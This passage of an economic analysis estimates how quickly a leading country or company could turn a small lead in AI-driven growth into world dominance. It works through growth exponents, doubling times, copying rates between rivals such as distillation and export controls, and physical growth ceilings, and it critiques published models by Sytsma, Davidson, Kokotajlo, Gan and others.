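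The measures do poorly against an explosion partly because they are small. Strong denial lowers a_x by 0.06, and a_x can be as high as 0.5, so in most explosive runs the technology gap is still self-reinforcing afterwards. A policy that cut a leader off from chips completely might lower a_x by far more. The good results in the other column come from only about 80 runs.

### Why the model cannot produce dominance within months

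With a_x at its maximum of 0.5 and no other feedback, a ten percent lead takes 7.8 years to become a hundredfold one. If the other coefficients also help, with b and d both 1, a_z at −0.09 and plentiful hardware, the whole gap grows at 1.25 a year and the time falls to 3.1 years (own arithmetic). No combination in the ranges is much faster than that without a head start. The model therefore can't be used to test whether dominance within months is possible, because its ranges exclude it.

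The maximum for a_x comes from Eth and Davidson's estimates of how much automation would speed up AI research. Sytsma starts with software efficiency that doubles every six months, a growth rate of 1.4 a year. Automated research makes this growth four times as fast, so software efficiency grows 4.2 a year faster for a leader with automated research than for a follower without it. He then assumes that half of software progress matters for technology in general, and that a quarter of the extra speed remains after copying. The product is 0.53, which he rounds to 0.5.

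Sytsma supports the figure of one half by citing evidence that better algorithms account for 40 to 60 percent of progress in frontier AI, but that is a different quantity from the share of software progress that improves technology across the economy. Sytsma gives no source for the figure of one quarter. If half of the extra speed survived copying, the maximum would be about 1, and a ten percent lead would grow to a hundredfold lead in under four years through a_x alone (own arithmetic).

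A more basic problem is that the calculation produces a difference between two growth rates, while a_x is a feedback coefficient. The two are easy to confuse because both are expressed per year. If the leader's technology grows 0.5 a year faster, that number should be added to the equation for x whatever the size of the gap, as the head start is. The model instead multiplies it by the gap. A ten percent lead then widens by only 0.05 a year, while a hundredfold lead widens by 2.3 a year, which means the leader's technology improves tenfold a year relative to the follower's (own arithmetic).

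The mistake happens to make little difference to the total time. A constant difference of 0.5 turns a ten percent lead into a hundredfold one in nine years instead of 7.8. The mistake matters more for what a follower can do. A constant difference disappears as soon as the follower automates its own research, whereas a feedback coefficient keeps widening the gap even if both sides have the same kind of AI.

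For a small lead, the feedback coefficient before copying is ε × g, the scale exponent times the growth rate. In a fully automated economy that doubles every year with ε = 0.2, it is 0.14 a year. In software it could be much larger. With Davidson and Houlden's median assumptions (a doubling time of 11 days and ε = 0.05), it starts at 1.15 a year, and in their most favourable case at nearly 10 (own arithmetic). In the median case it turns negative after about four months, because improvements get harder to find. A coefficient that stays at 0.5 for 20 years is therefore too low for the peak of a software explosion and lasts far too long.

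Sytsma describes the constant coefficients as a first approximation and notes that if copying became stronger as the gap widened, runs in which the gap now grows without limit would settle at a very large but finite gap. The model helps show which feedbacks could overcome copying and which policies would weaken those feedbacks, but I would put little weight on its dates.

### Does copying speed up along with invention?

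The threshold assumes that c stays the same while growth accelerates. Davidson and Kokotajlo disagree about this.

Kokotajlo argues that leaks, spying and reverse engineering happen at the pace of the people who do them. If the leader's AI makes progress 100 times as fast as today, engineers elsewhere still need months to buy a new product, work out how it was made and adapt their own factories, and by then the product is obsolete. He also expects secrets to leak less, because once AI does the research, no human employee knows the important details, and a rival can't place a human spy in a company staffed by AI.

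Davidson asks why AI should speed up invention more than copying, when copiers have AI too and can study a finished product. He thinks spies and hackers account for a small part of copying, and that most of it comes from what companies publish and sell.

Kokotajlo and Davidson were partly picturing different rivals. Kokotajlo pictured a leader with superhuman AI and a rival that relies on people. He accepts that copying could speed up almost as much as invention if both had equally good AI, but claims they won't. In the AI 2027 scenario, a project six months behind has not yet reached the level of the best human researchers when the leader's research runs at 100 times human speed. Davidson concedes that a rival in that position might well copy too slowly.

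Davidson expects the easy gains in software to run out, after which the rival gets AI about as good as the leader's and has years of industrial growth to catch up. Kokotajlo expects the industrial boom to overlap with the software explosion, so that the leader already owns more than half of the world's useful capital by the time the rival's AI is comparable. Davidson agrees that this would be enough for dominance, but doubts that capital will double in less than three months that early.

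Whether the formula has a threshold depends on how much copying speeds up with growth. If copying speeds up in proportion to growth, c is a fixed multiple of g, and εg − c has the same sign at every growth rate. With 3 percent growth and a five-year half-life, c is 4.6 times g. No estimate of ε is close to 4.6, so no lead would grow. If copying speeds up with the square root of growth, a threshold exists but is much harder to reach. The economy would have to double in less than about four months at ε = 0.55, compared with 33 months if copying speed were fixed, and in less than 16 days at ε = 0.2, compared with a year (own arithmetic).

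Gan's model shows the same thing in terms of the lag, the number of months the follower is behind. The follower's AI improves through its own research and by closing a fraction δ of the gap each month. If the leader advances at a steady speed v and the follower's own research would advance it at a slower speed w, the gap settles at (v − w)/δ. If both speeds rise tenfold and δ doesn't change, the gap grows tenfold but the lag stays the same. This is Kokotajlo's case, in which the lead ratio climbs rapidly. If δ also rises tenfold, the gap stays the same and the lag shrinks to a tenth, as Davidson would expect.

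Gan puts δ at 10.6 percent a month, which gives the 6.5-month half-life in the first table. The figure comes from two judgements by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, that the follower is about six months behind and that it would need about 12 months to catch a leader that stopped completely. If the follower relied only on its own research at a constant speed, it would close a six-month gap in six months. The longer time implies that most of its present speed comes from copying, which falls toward zero as the gap closes. In the fitted model, copying supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress at the start.

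That share is sensitive to the first judgement. In a simpler version of the model with constant research speeds, the share is 94 percent if the follower is four months behind and 58 percent if eight months behind. Nobody has measured it directly.

Taken at face value, Gan's rate would almost exactly cancel the feedback in Davidson and Houlden's median software explosion. At ε = 0.05, a small lead grows only if software doubles in less than ten days, and their median doubling time is 11 days. At ε = 0.12 the limit is 24 days, so the lead would grow despite the copying (own arithmetic). The comparison treats Gan's capability index as the logarithm of software quality, which is a rough match at best.

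### Copying of AI models in 2025 and 2026

AI developers have copied each other quickly. OpenAI announced o1, a model trained to reason at length, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, four months later. Davidson notes that OpenAI's announcement alone, which included a graph of how performance rose with thinking time, made similar models much easier to build.

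A faster method is *distillation*, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that Chinese organisations use the output of leading American models in increasingly sophisticated ways, partly to make up for restrictions on chips (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). Tilmanr and Schaeffer note that American work also reaches Chinese models through purchased training environments, espionage and returning staff, among other ways. They single out distillation because it plausibly matters a lot and could be stopped.

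Distillation can make copying faster than human pace, since a rival can start as soon as the leader sells access to a model, and computers do most of the work. But a leader that kept its best models for internal use would leave rivals with only older ones to distil.

The reported performance gap between American and Chinese models also narrowed during 2026, although American progress was speeding up. According to Bloomberg Intelligence figures in ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), the gap averaged 10 to 15 percent over the year before, then fell to 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 percent, though the state-owned newspaper may have used a different measure. Because these figures are based on test scores, they show only the direction of the change.

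Lags measured in months allow a rough test of whether copying speeds up along with invention. The middle of the UK AI Security Institute's range for how far open-weight models trail on narrow cyber skills fell from 8 months in 2025 to 5.5 more recently. Over a similar period, Anthropic's models began to improve about twice as fast, according to METR. The lag would still be about 8 months if copying had stayed at the same pace, and about 4 if it had sped up as much as invention. The 5.5-month lag implies that copying became about 45 percent faster while invention doubled in speed, which is close to the square-root case (own arithmetic).

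This is weak evidence, because it combines one set of skills with one company's speed-up, and the developers of open-weight models also gained chips and staff over the period. It suggests that both positions are too extreme for software today, and that the threshold is higher than a constant c implies. It provides little evidence about factories and machines, where a copier needs parts and tools as well as knowledge.

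Policy could change the trend. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind. If effective compute keeps growing at its recent pace, a nine-month lag is an eightfold lead in effective compute, and at twice that pace it is a 64-fold lead (own arithmetic).

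### What it costs a leader to prevent copying

A leader can lower c, but usually by giving up some growth. Davidson notes that American companies would compete to sell new technology abroad, and that most of the workers and factories needed to use it are outside the United States. The government would have to block many profitable sales, making the country poorer in the short run but raising its share of world output later. He concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop copying. He thinks this effort would most likely come from the United States and its allies extending their chip export controls, though a small group that had seized power might also attempt it.

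A small lead grows only if εg is above c, so isolation helps only if it slows copying by a larger proportion than it slows growth. In the automated economy that doubles every year, with ε = 0.2 and a five-year half-life, εg equals c. A ban that slowed growth by a fifth and halved copying would let the lead grow there, while one that halved growth and slowed copying by a third would shrink it (own arithmetic).

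Secrecy would also have to last, because once growth reaches its ceiling, the scale effect disappears and only copying is left. With a five-year half-life, a 99-fold lead would fall to twofold in about 14 years, and at Gan's rate for AI models it would take a year and a half (own arithmetic). Davidson describes how a leader could avoid this by using a temporary lead to claim resources that others can't copy, above all the sun's energy in space. A country with 60 percent of world output might get only 60 percent of those resources, so claiming them would not create dominance by itself. But a country that had already reached 90 percent could make its share permanent.

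## Which parameter ranges turn decades into months

Without copying, the time from a 10 percent lead to a 99 percent share depends almost entirely on the scale exponent ε and the starting doubling time D. The table covers the range of both values found in the literature, from today's 3 percent growth to AI software that doubles every 11 days. Figures without a named source are this report's own calculations.

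| Starting doubling time D | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.55 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 years (3 percent growth) | 650 years | 330 years | 130 years | 60 years | 33 years |
| 2.6 years (30 percent growth) | 75 years | 37 years | 15 years | 6.9 years | 3.8 years |
| 1 year | 28 years | 14 years | 5.7 years | 2.6 years | 17 months |
| 3 months | 7.1 years | 3.5 years | 17 months | 8 months | 4.3 months |
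| 1 month | 2.4 years | 14 months | 5.7 months | 2.6 months | 6 weeks |
| 11 days | 10 months | 5 months | 2 months | 4 weeks | 16 days |
| Doublings the leader needs | 115 | 59 | 26 | 14 | 10 |

The time to dominance is proportional to the doubling time D and roughly inversely proportional to the growth exponent ε. At today's growth rate, it is at least 33 years for any exponent up to 1. It falls below a year only if D is a few months or less, and at small exponents D has to be a few weeks.

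### What dominance within a year would take

OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double digit growth* lists three forecasts of yearly growth: 10 to 15 percent from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, 30 percent or more from the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, and 100 percent from the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas. According to the article, double-digit growth is extremely unlikely in advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years. At ε = 0.55, the time to dominance would be 13 to 19 years under Amodei's forecast, 7 years or less under Aschenbrenner's, and 2.6 years under Douglas's. For dominance within a year, output would have to double in less than 4.6 months.

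The formula assumes that every gain starts producing further gains immediately. In practice, a company has to train a new model before the model can do research, and build a factory before the factory can make machines. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time for one cycle of this feedback loop the *generation time*. He shows that if the generation time can't fall below some minimum, growth can keep accelerating but can't become infinite in a finite time.

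The generation time also limits how quickly a small lead can widen. In a step-by-step version of the growth equation, a principal of size W grows to W × (1 + kW^ε) in one generation. However large k is, one generation multiplies the logarithm of the lead ratio (the leader's size divided by its rival's) by less than 1 + ε. Widening the lead ratio from 1.1 to 99 multiplies its logarithm by 48, so it takes more than ln 48 / ln(1 + ε) generations.

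| | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.55 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest D for dominance within a year | 13 days | 26 days | 2 months | 4.6 months | 8 months |
| Fewest rounds of feedback | 80 | 41 | 18 | 9 | 6 |
| Longest round for dominance within a year | 4.5 days | 9 days | 20 days | 6 weeks | 2 months |

In physical industry, the length of each round often limits speed more than D does. A new robot factory currently takes at least six months to build. If each round took that long, a ten percent lead would take at least three years to become a 99 percent share at ε = 1, and eleven years at ε = 0.2, however short D was.

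Software rounds can be much shorter, but the fastest published cases need rounds of about three or four days. Davidson and Houlden's median exponent of 0.05 requires 80 rounds in about ten months, and their most favourable case requires 11 rounds in five weeks. Ord's examples of feedback include AI that fine-tunes itself or rewrites the software around it, which could plausibly take days. They also include improvements to a model's main training run, which currently takes months.

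### Which leads survive copying

A small lead grows from the start only if D is shorter than ε times the half-life of a gap. By the formula for time to dominance, this means the time in the first table has to be less than about 1.4 times the half-life.

With a five-year half-life, a lead therefore widens wherever the table shows about seven years or less. That covers 20 of the 30 combinations, though one of them (ε = 0.05, D = 3 months) is exactly at the limit. With the 6.5-month half-life that Gan's model gives for AI software, the limit is about nine months, and Davidson and Houlden's median case, at ten months, is just above it.

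At today's growth rate and ε = 1, a ten percent lead would widen only if copying took more than 23 years to halve the gap. At ε = 0.25, it would have to take more than 90 years. Rivals can copy most technologies sooner than that.

Only 8 of the 30 combinations pass if gaps have a five-year half-life at today's growth rate and copying speeds up with the square root of growth, as the 2026 lags in AI models weakly suggest. Those 8 have D of a year or less at ε = 1, three months or less at ε = 0.55, and 11 days at ε = 0.25. If copying instead speeds up in proportion to growth, none pass.

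With a fixed copying rate, a lead that fails the test can still widen later, but the leader then needs more doublings.

### How many doublings are left

The bottom row of the first table gives the number of doublings the leader needs, which doesn't depend on D. With faster growth, the leader reaches dominance sooner but after the same number of doublings.

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) estimates that energy use on Earth could rise by three to four factors of ten (10 to 13 doublings), and that sunlight could power a billion times as many humanoid robots as exist today (30 doublings). But people have built fewer than 100,000 of these robots, so many of the 30 doublings would only bring robots up to the scale of the existing economy. The 10 to 13 doublings are therefore the better guide to a principal's share of total output. Capturing the sun's whole output would allow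 about 30 doublings.

If growth stops for both owners when the leader has grown by a factor G, the lead ratio R at that point satisfies

R^ε = 1 + G^ε × (R₀^ε − 1)

where R₀ is the first lead ratio. For a ten percent lead, this gives the following ratios.

| Growth available to the leader | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.55 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousandfold (10 doublings) | 1.14 | 1.21 | 1.7 | 9 | 99 or more |
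| Ten-thousandfold (13 doublings) | 1.16 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 60 | 99 or more |
| Billionfold (30 doublings) | 1.3 | 2.1 | 99 or more | 99 or more | 99 or more |

On Earth alone, a ten percent lead grows to a 99 percent share only at ε = 1, though it could come close at ε = 0.55. At ε = 0.2, the value from the model of automated research, it needs 31 doublings, slightly more than even the sun would allow. With ten-thousandfold growth, the lead would stop at a ratio of 1.8, a 64 percent share. If D were one year, it would stop after about six years, before the seven years that the formula gives for dominance.

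A larger initial lead greatly reduces the number of doublings needed. At ε = 0.2, a leader that starts three times as large as its rival needs 13 doublings instead of 31. By Davidson and Hadshar's estimate, 13 doublings is about the most possible on Earth.

The outcome after the ceiling depends on which limit the owners reach. If they draw on one energy supply that runs out for both at once, their shares stop changing. If each can grow to the same maximum size on its own, the rival gets there one lag later and the ratio falls back to one. A ten percent lead is a lag of about 0.14 D, or seven weeks if D is a year. In this second case, a leader could reach 99 to 1 and lose nearly all of its advantage within two months, unless it had used the time to claim resources that its rival needs.

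Growth could also reach a top speed while there is still room to expand. After that, both owners double equally fast, and the ratio of their sizes stays at the factor by which the leader grows in one lag. Estimates of the shortest possible doubling time for an advanced solar-powered economy run from ten days to a month. With a seven-week lag, the leader would end up 3 to 34 times as large as its rival, a share of 76 to 97 percent. To reach 99 percent, it would have to double every eight days. If the leader started 50 percent ahead, its rival would lag by about seven months, and doubling every 34 days would be enough to reach 99 percent.

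### The published scenarios on the map

The table shows how long a ten percent lead takes to become 99 to 1 without copying, under each of the main published estimates.

| Scenario | ε | D | Time | Doublings needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World history's exponent at today's growth | 0.55 | 23 years | 60 years | 14 |
| Automated industry, low exponent | 0.2 | 1 year | 7 years | 31 |
| Automated industry, high exponent | 1 | 1 year | 17 months | 10 |
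| Software, Chan and colleagues' central estimates | 0.39 | 4.5 months | 17 months | 18 |
| Software, Davidson and Houlden's median | 0.05 | 11 days | 10 months | 115 |
| Software, Davidson and Houlden's most favourable case | 0.43 | 11 days | 5 weeks | 17 |

The 60-year figure assumes that Roodman's exponent for the whole world applies to a single isolated owner. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) also supports the exponent's value. It finds that a quadratic hyperbola, which corresponds to ε = 0.5, fits world output from 1 to 1973 CE better than a simple hyperbola, which corresponds to ε = 1. For population, the simple hyperbola fits better. At today's growth rate, an exponent of 0.5 gives 66 years and an exponent of 1 gives 33, so the answer changes by a factor of two depending on whether size means output or people. Both series end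 in 1973, before most of the slowdown that makes a constant exponent doubtful.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the first doubling time of automated industry in two ways. Each year, American factories produce about half the value of their buildings and equipment, which suggests a doubling time of about two years, or one year or less if AI runs the factories better and around the clock. The second method, based on how long a humanoid robot takes to pay for itself, also gives about a year once the cost of new factories is included. The number of robots is growing much more slowly at present. Denain and Rivière find that production doubles about every three years on average across robot types.

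The exponent ε comes from experience curves, which measure how much an industry's costs fall as its total production rises. In the industries cited, production typically has to double between one and five times before costs halve. If a robot costs half as much to make, robots multiply twice as fast, so ε is between 0.2 and 1.

For the economy as a whole, Davidson and Hadshar use the finding by Bloom and his co-authors that research effort has to double three times for productivity to double. This gives ε = 0.33 and a time of 4.3 years. The model of automated research uses the same finding but gets 0.25 for a principal's machines, or 0.2 for its output. The estimates differ because Davidson and Hadshar assume that total past research doubles whenever the number of robots does. When growth accelerates, each generation of robots has less time to do research before the next one outnumbers it,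 so total research grows more slowly than the number of robots. The lower values are therefore more accurate when growth is accelerating, and they raise the number of doublings from 20 to between 26 and 31.

**Software.** In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) use the central estimates from a September 2026 working paper by Chan and colleagues to illustrate the mathematics of an intelligence explosion. With ε = 0.39 and a starting doubling time of 4.5 months, the equation reaches infinity after 16.65 months. Li, Gao and colleagues say the resulting dates aren't forecasts.

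The returns to research in these estimates are r = 1.39, only a little above Davidson and Houlden's median of 1.2. The exponent is eight times as high as theirs, mainly because Chan and colleagues assume that doubling research labour makes progress 2.6 times as fast, while Davidson and Houlden assume 1.23 times. With r still at 1.39 but the weaker labour effect, ε falls to 0.08 and the time rises from 17 months to more than six years. In Ord's version of the equation, doubling labour can at most double the speed of progress, because researchers duplicate each other's work. I would give the 17-month figure less weight because the assumption that doubling labour more than doubles that speed needs strong evidence.

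The median software case looks fast only because D is so short. It takes 115 doublings, more than even the highest estimated ceiling for software, 106. A larger initial lead requires fewer doublings. At the recent pace, a six-month lag is a fourfold lead in effective compute. If all of that lead were in software, the leader would need 37 doublings, just below the lowest estimated ceiling of 40. On the median estimates, however, the exponent turns negative after about 12 doublings, so the lead would stop widening long before the leader reached 37.

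Only the most favourable case comfortably passes both the copying and ceiling tests, and it requires a high exponent and very fast progress. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

In Sytsma's RAND simulations, runs with a self-reinforcing technology gap took about ten years on average to reach a hundredfold income gap. On the map, this corresponds to a doubling time of 17 months at ε = 0.2 or about four years at ε = 0.55. The comparison is approximate because the simulations begin with a head start of 3 to 24 months instead of a ten percent lead, and because the average includes only runs that reached the gap within 20 years. Including slower runs would raise the average.

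The company in Davidson's Forethought essay starts with $1 trillion of capital and doubles it every month, with no scale effect. Its nine-month figure isn't comparable with the others because it is the time to pass half of the world's capital. To own 99 percent, the company would have to double its capital about 15 times, which would take about 15 months, and keep its monopoly on the best AI throughout.

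Kokotajlo goes further in his reply to the Forethought essay. He thinks even a small nation with a lead of years in the intelligence explosion, or perhaps only months, could outgrow the world if others didn't attack it or impose a very strong trade embargo. Suppose a country starts with half a percent of world output and the rest of the world doesn't grow for six months. The country's output would have to double every 24 days to pass half of world output by the end of that period, and every 13 days to reach 99 percent. These speeds are near the estimated physical limit, and the country would need them almost from the first day.

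### Which inputs matter most

The next table varies one input at a time over the range of published values. For the last three rows, ε is 0.55 and D is one year.

| Input | Range | Change in the date | Doublings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting doubling time D | 23 years to 11 days | 770-fold | No change |
| Scale exponent ε | 0.05 to 1 | 20-fold | 115 to 10 |
| First lead ratio | 1.01 to 10 | 1.3-fold | 20 to 4 |
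| Target share | 90 to 99.9 percent | 2 percent | 10 to 18 |
| Copying | None to a five-year half-life | Almost none | 14 to 15 |

D affects the date most, but it doesn't decide whether dominance can happen before growth runs out.

ε matters for both the date and the growth required, and it is the input that researchers know least about. It can also be very close to zero, which makes average times misleading. Suppose every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The median time is then 2.9 starting doubling times, and there is a one in ten chance of more than 14. But the average is infinite, because very small exponents give such long times. Li and colleagues prove a similar result for their random model. A single "expected date" for dominance is therefore of little use, and a median with a range is better.

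Policy can change ε too. In Li and colleagues' model, a developer can lower ε to zero by diverting a growing share of its research effort from making AI more capable. With Chan and colleagues' estimates, that share would have to reach 47 percent when AI is ten times as capable as today and 85 percent when it is a thousand times as capable. Diverting a constant half would only make the explosion take 2.6 times as long.

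The initial lead has little effect on when the leader reaches near-total share, but a large effect on whether it gets there and on which owner wins. That lead need not be small. Davidson and Hadshar expect that AI could raise the output of human manual workers about tenfold before robots replace them, by directing them better, improving how firms are run and moving office workers into physical jobs. If the leader alone had such AI for a while, its output would rise from 1.1 times its rival's to 11 times. At ε = 0.2, it would then need only six or seven doublings instead of 31. It would lose this advantage if the rival got similar AI before those doublings were complete.

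When growth is hyperbolic, the exact threshold for dominance hardly matters, because the final increases in the lead take almost no time. In Sytsma's simulations, lowering the threshold from a hundredfold gap to a fiftyfold one adds only about one percentage point to the share of runs that reach it.

### Why published answers range from decades to weeks

Published estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Those in decades start from today's world economy, those in years describe factories and robots, and those in weeks or months describe software. Software has a much shorter D, but its estimated exponent, ε, is usually smaller than industry's. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss why the case for self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software. Software's smaller ε partly offsets its shorter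 D, which is why the median software case takes ten months instead of two weeks.

The sources also differ in what causes dominance. In Kokotajlo and Davidson's company examples, the leader has a head start during which it grows quickly and its rivals can't. With Roodman's exponent and in the industrial estimates, larger owners grow faster. In the first case, dominance within months requires only a very short doubling time and a head start long enough for several doublings. In the second, it also requires a large exponent and enough room to grow.

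Observers may not be able to tell in time whether progress is accelerating. Li and colleagues calculate how long an observer would need to distinguish accelerating from steady progress with a 5 percent chance of error, assuming the observer knows how fast improvements arrived at first and how much they would speed up if progress were accelerating. If AI advances through many 1 percent improvements, the observer needs about 6.6 months, which leaves about ten months before the equation reaches infinity. If each improvement doubles capability, the observer needs about 17 months, which leaves less than two.
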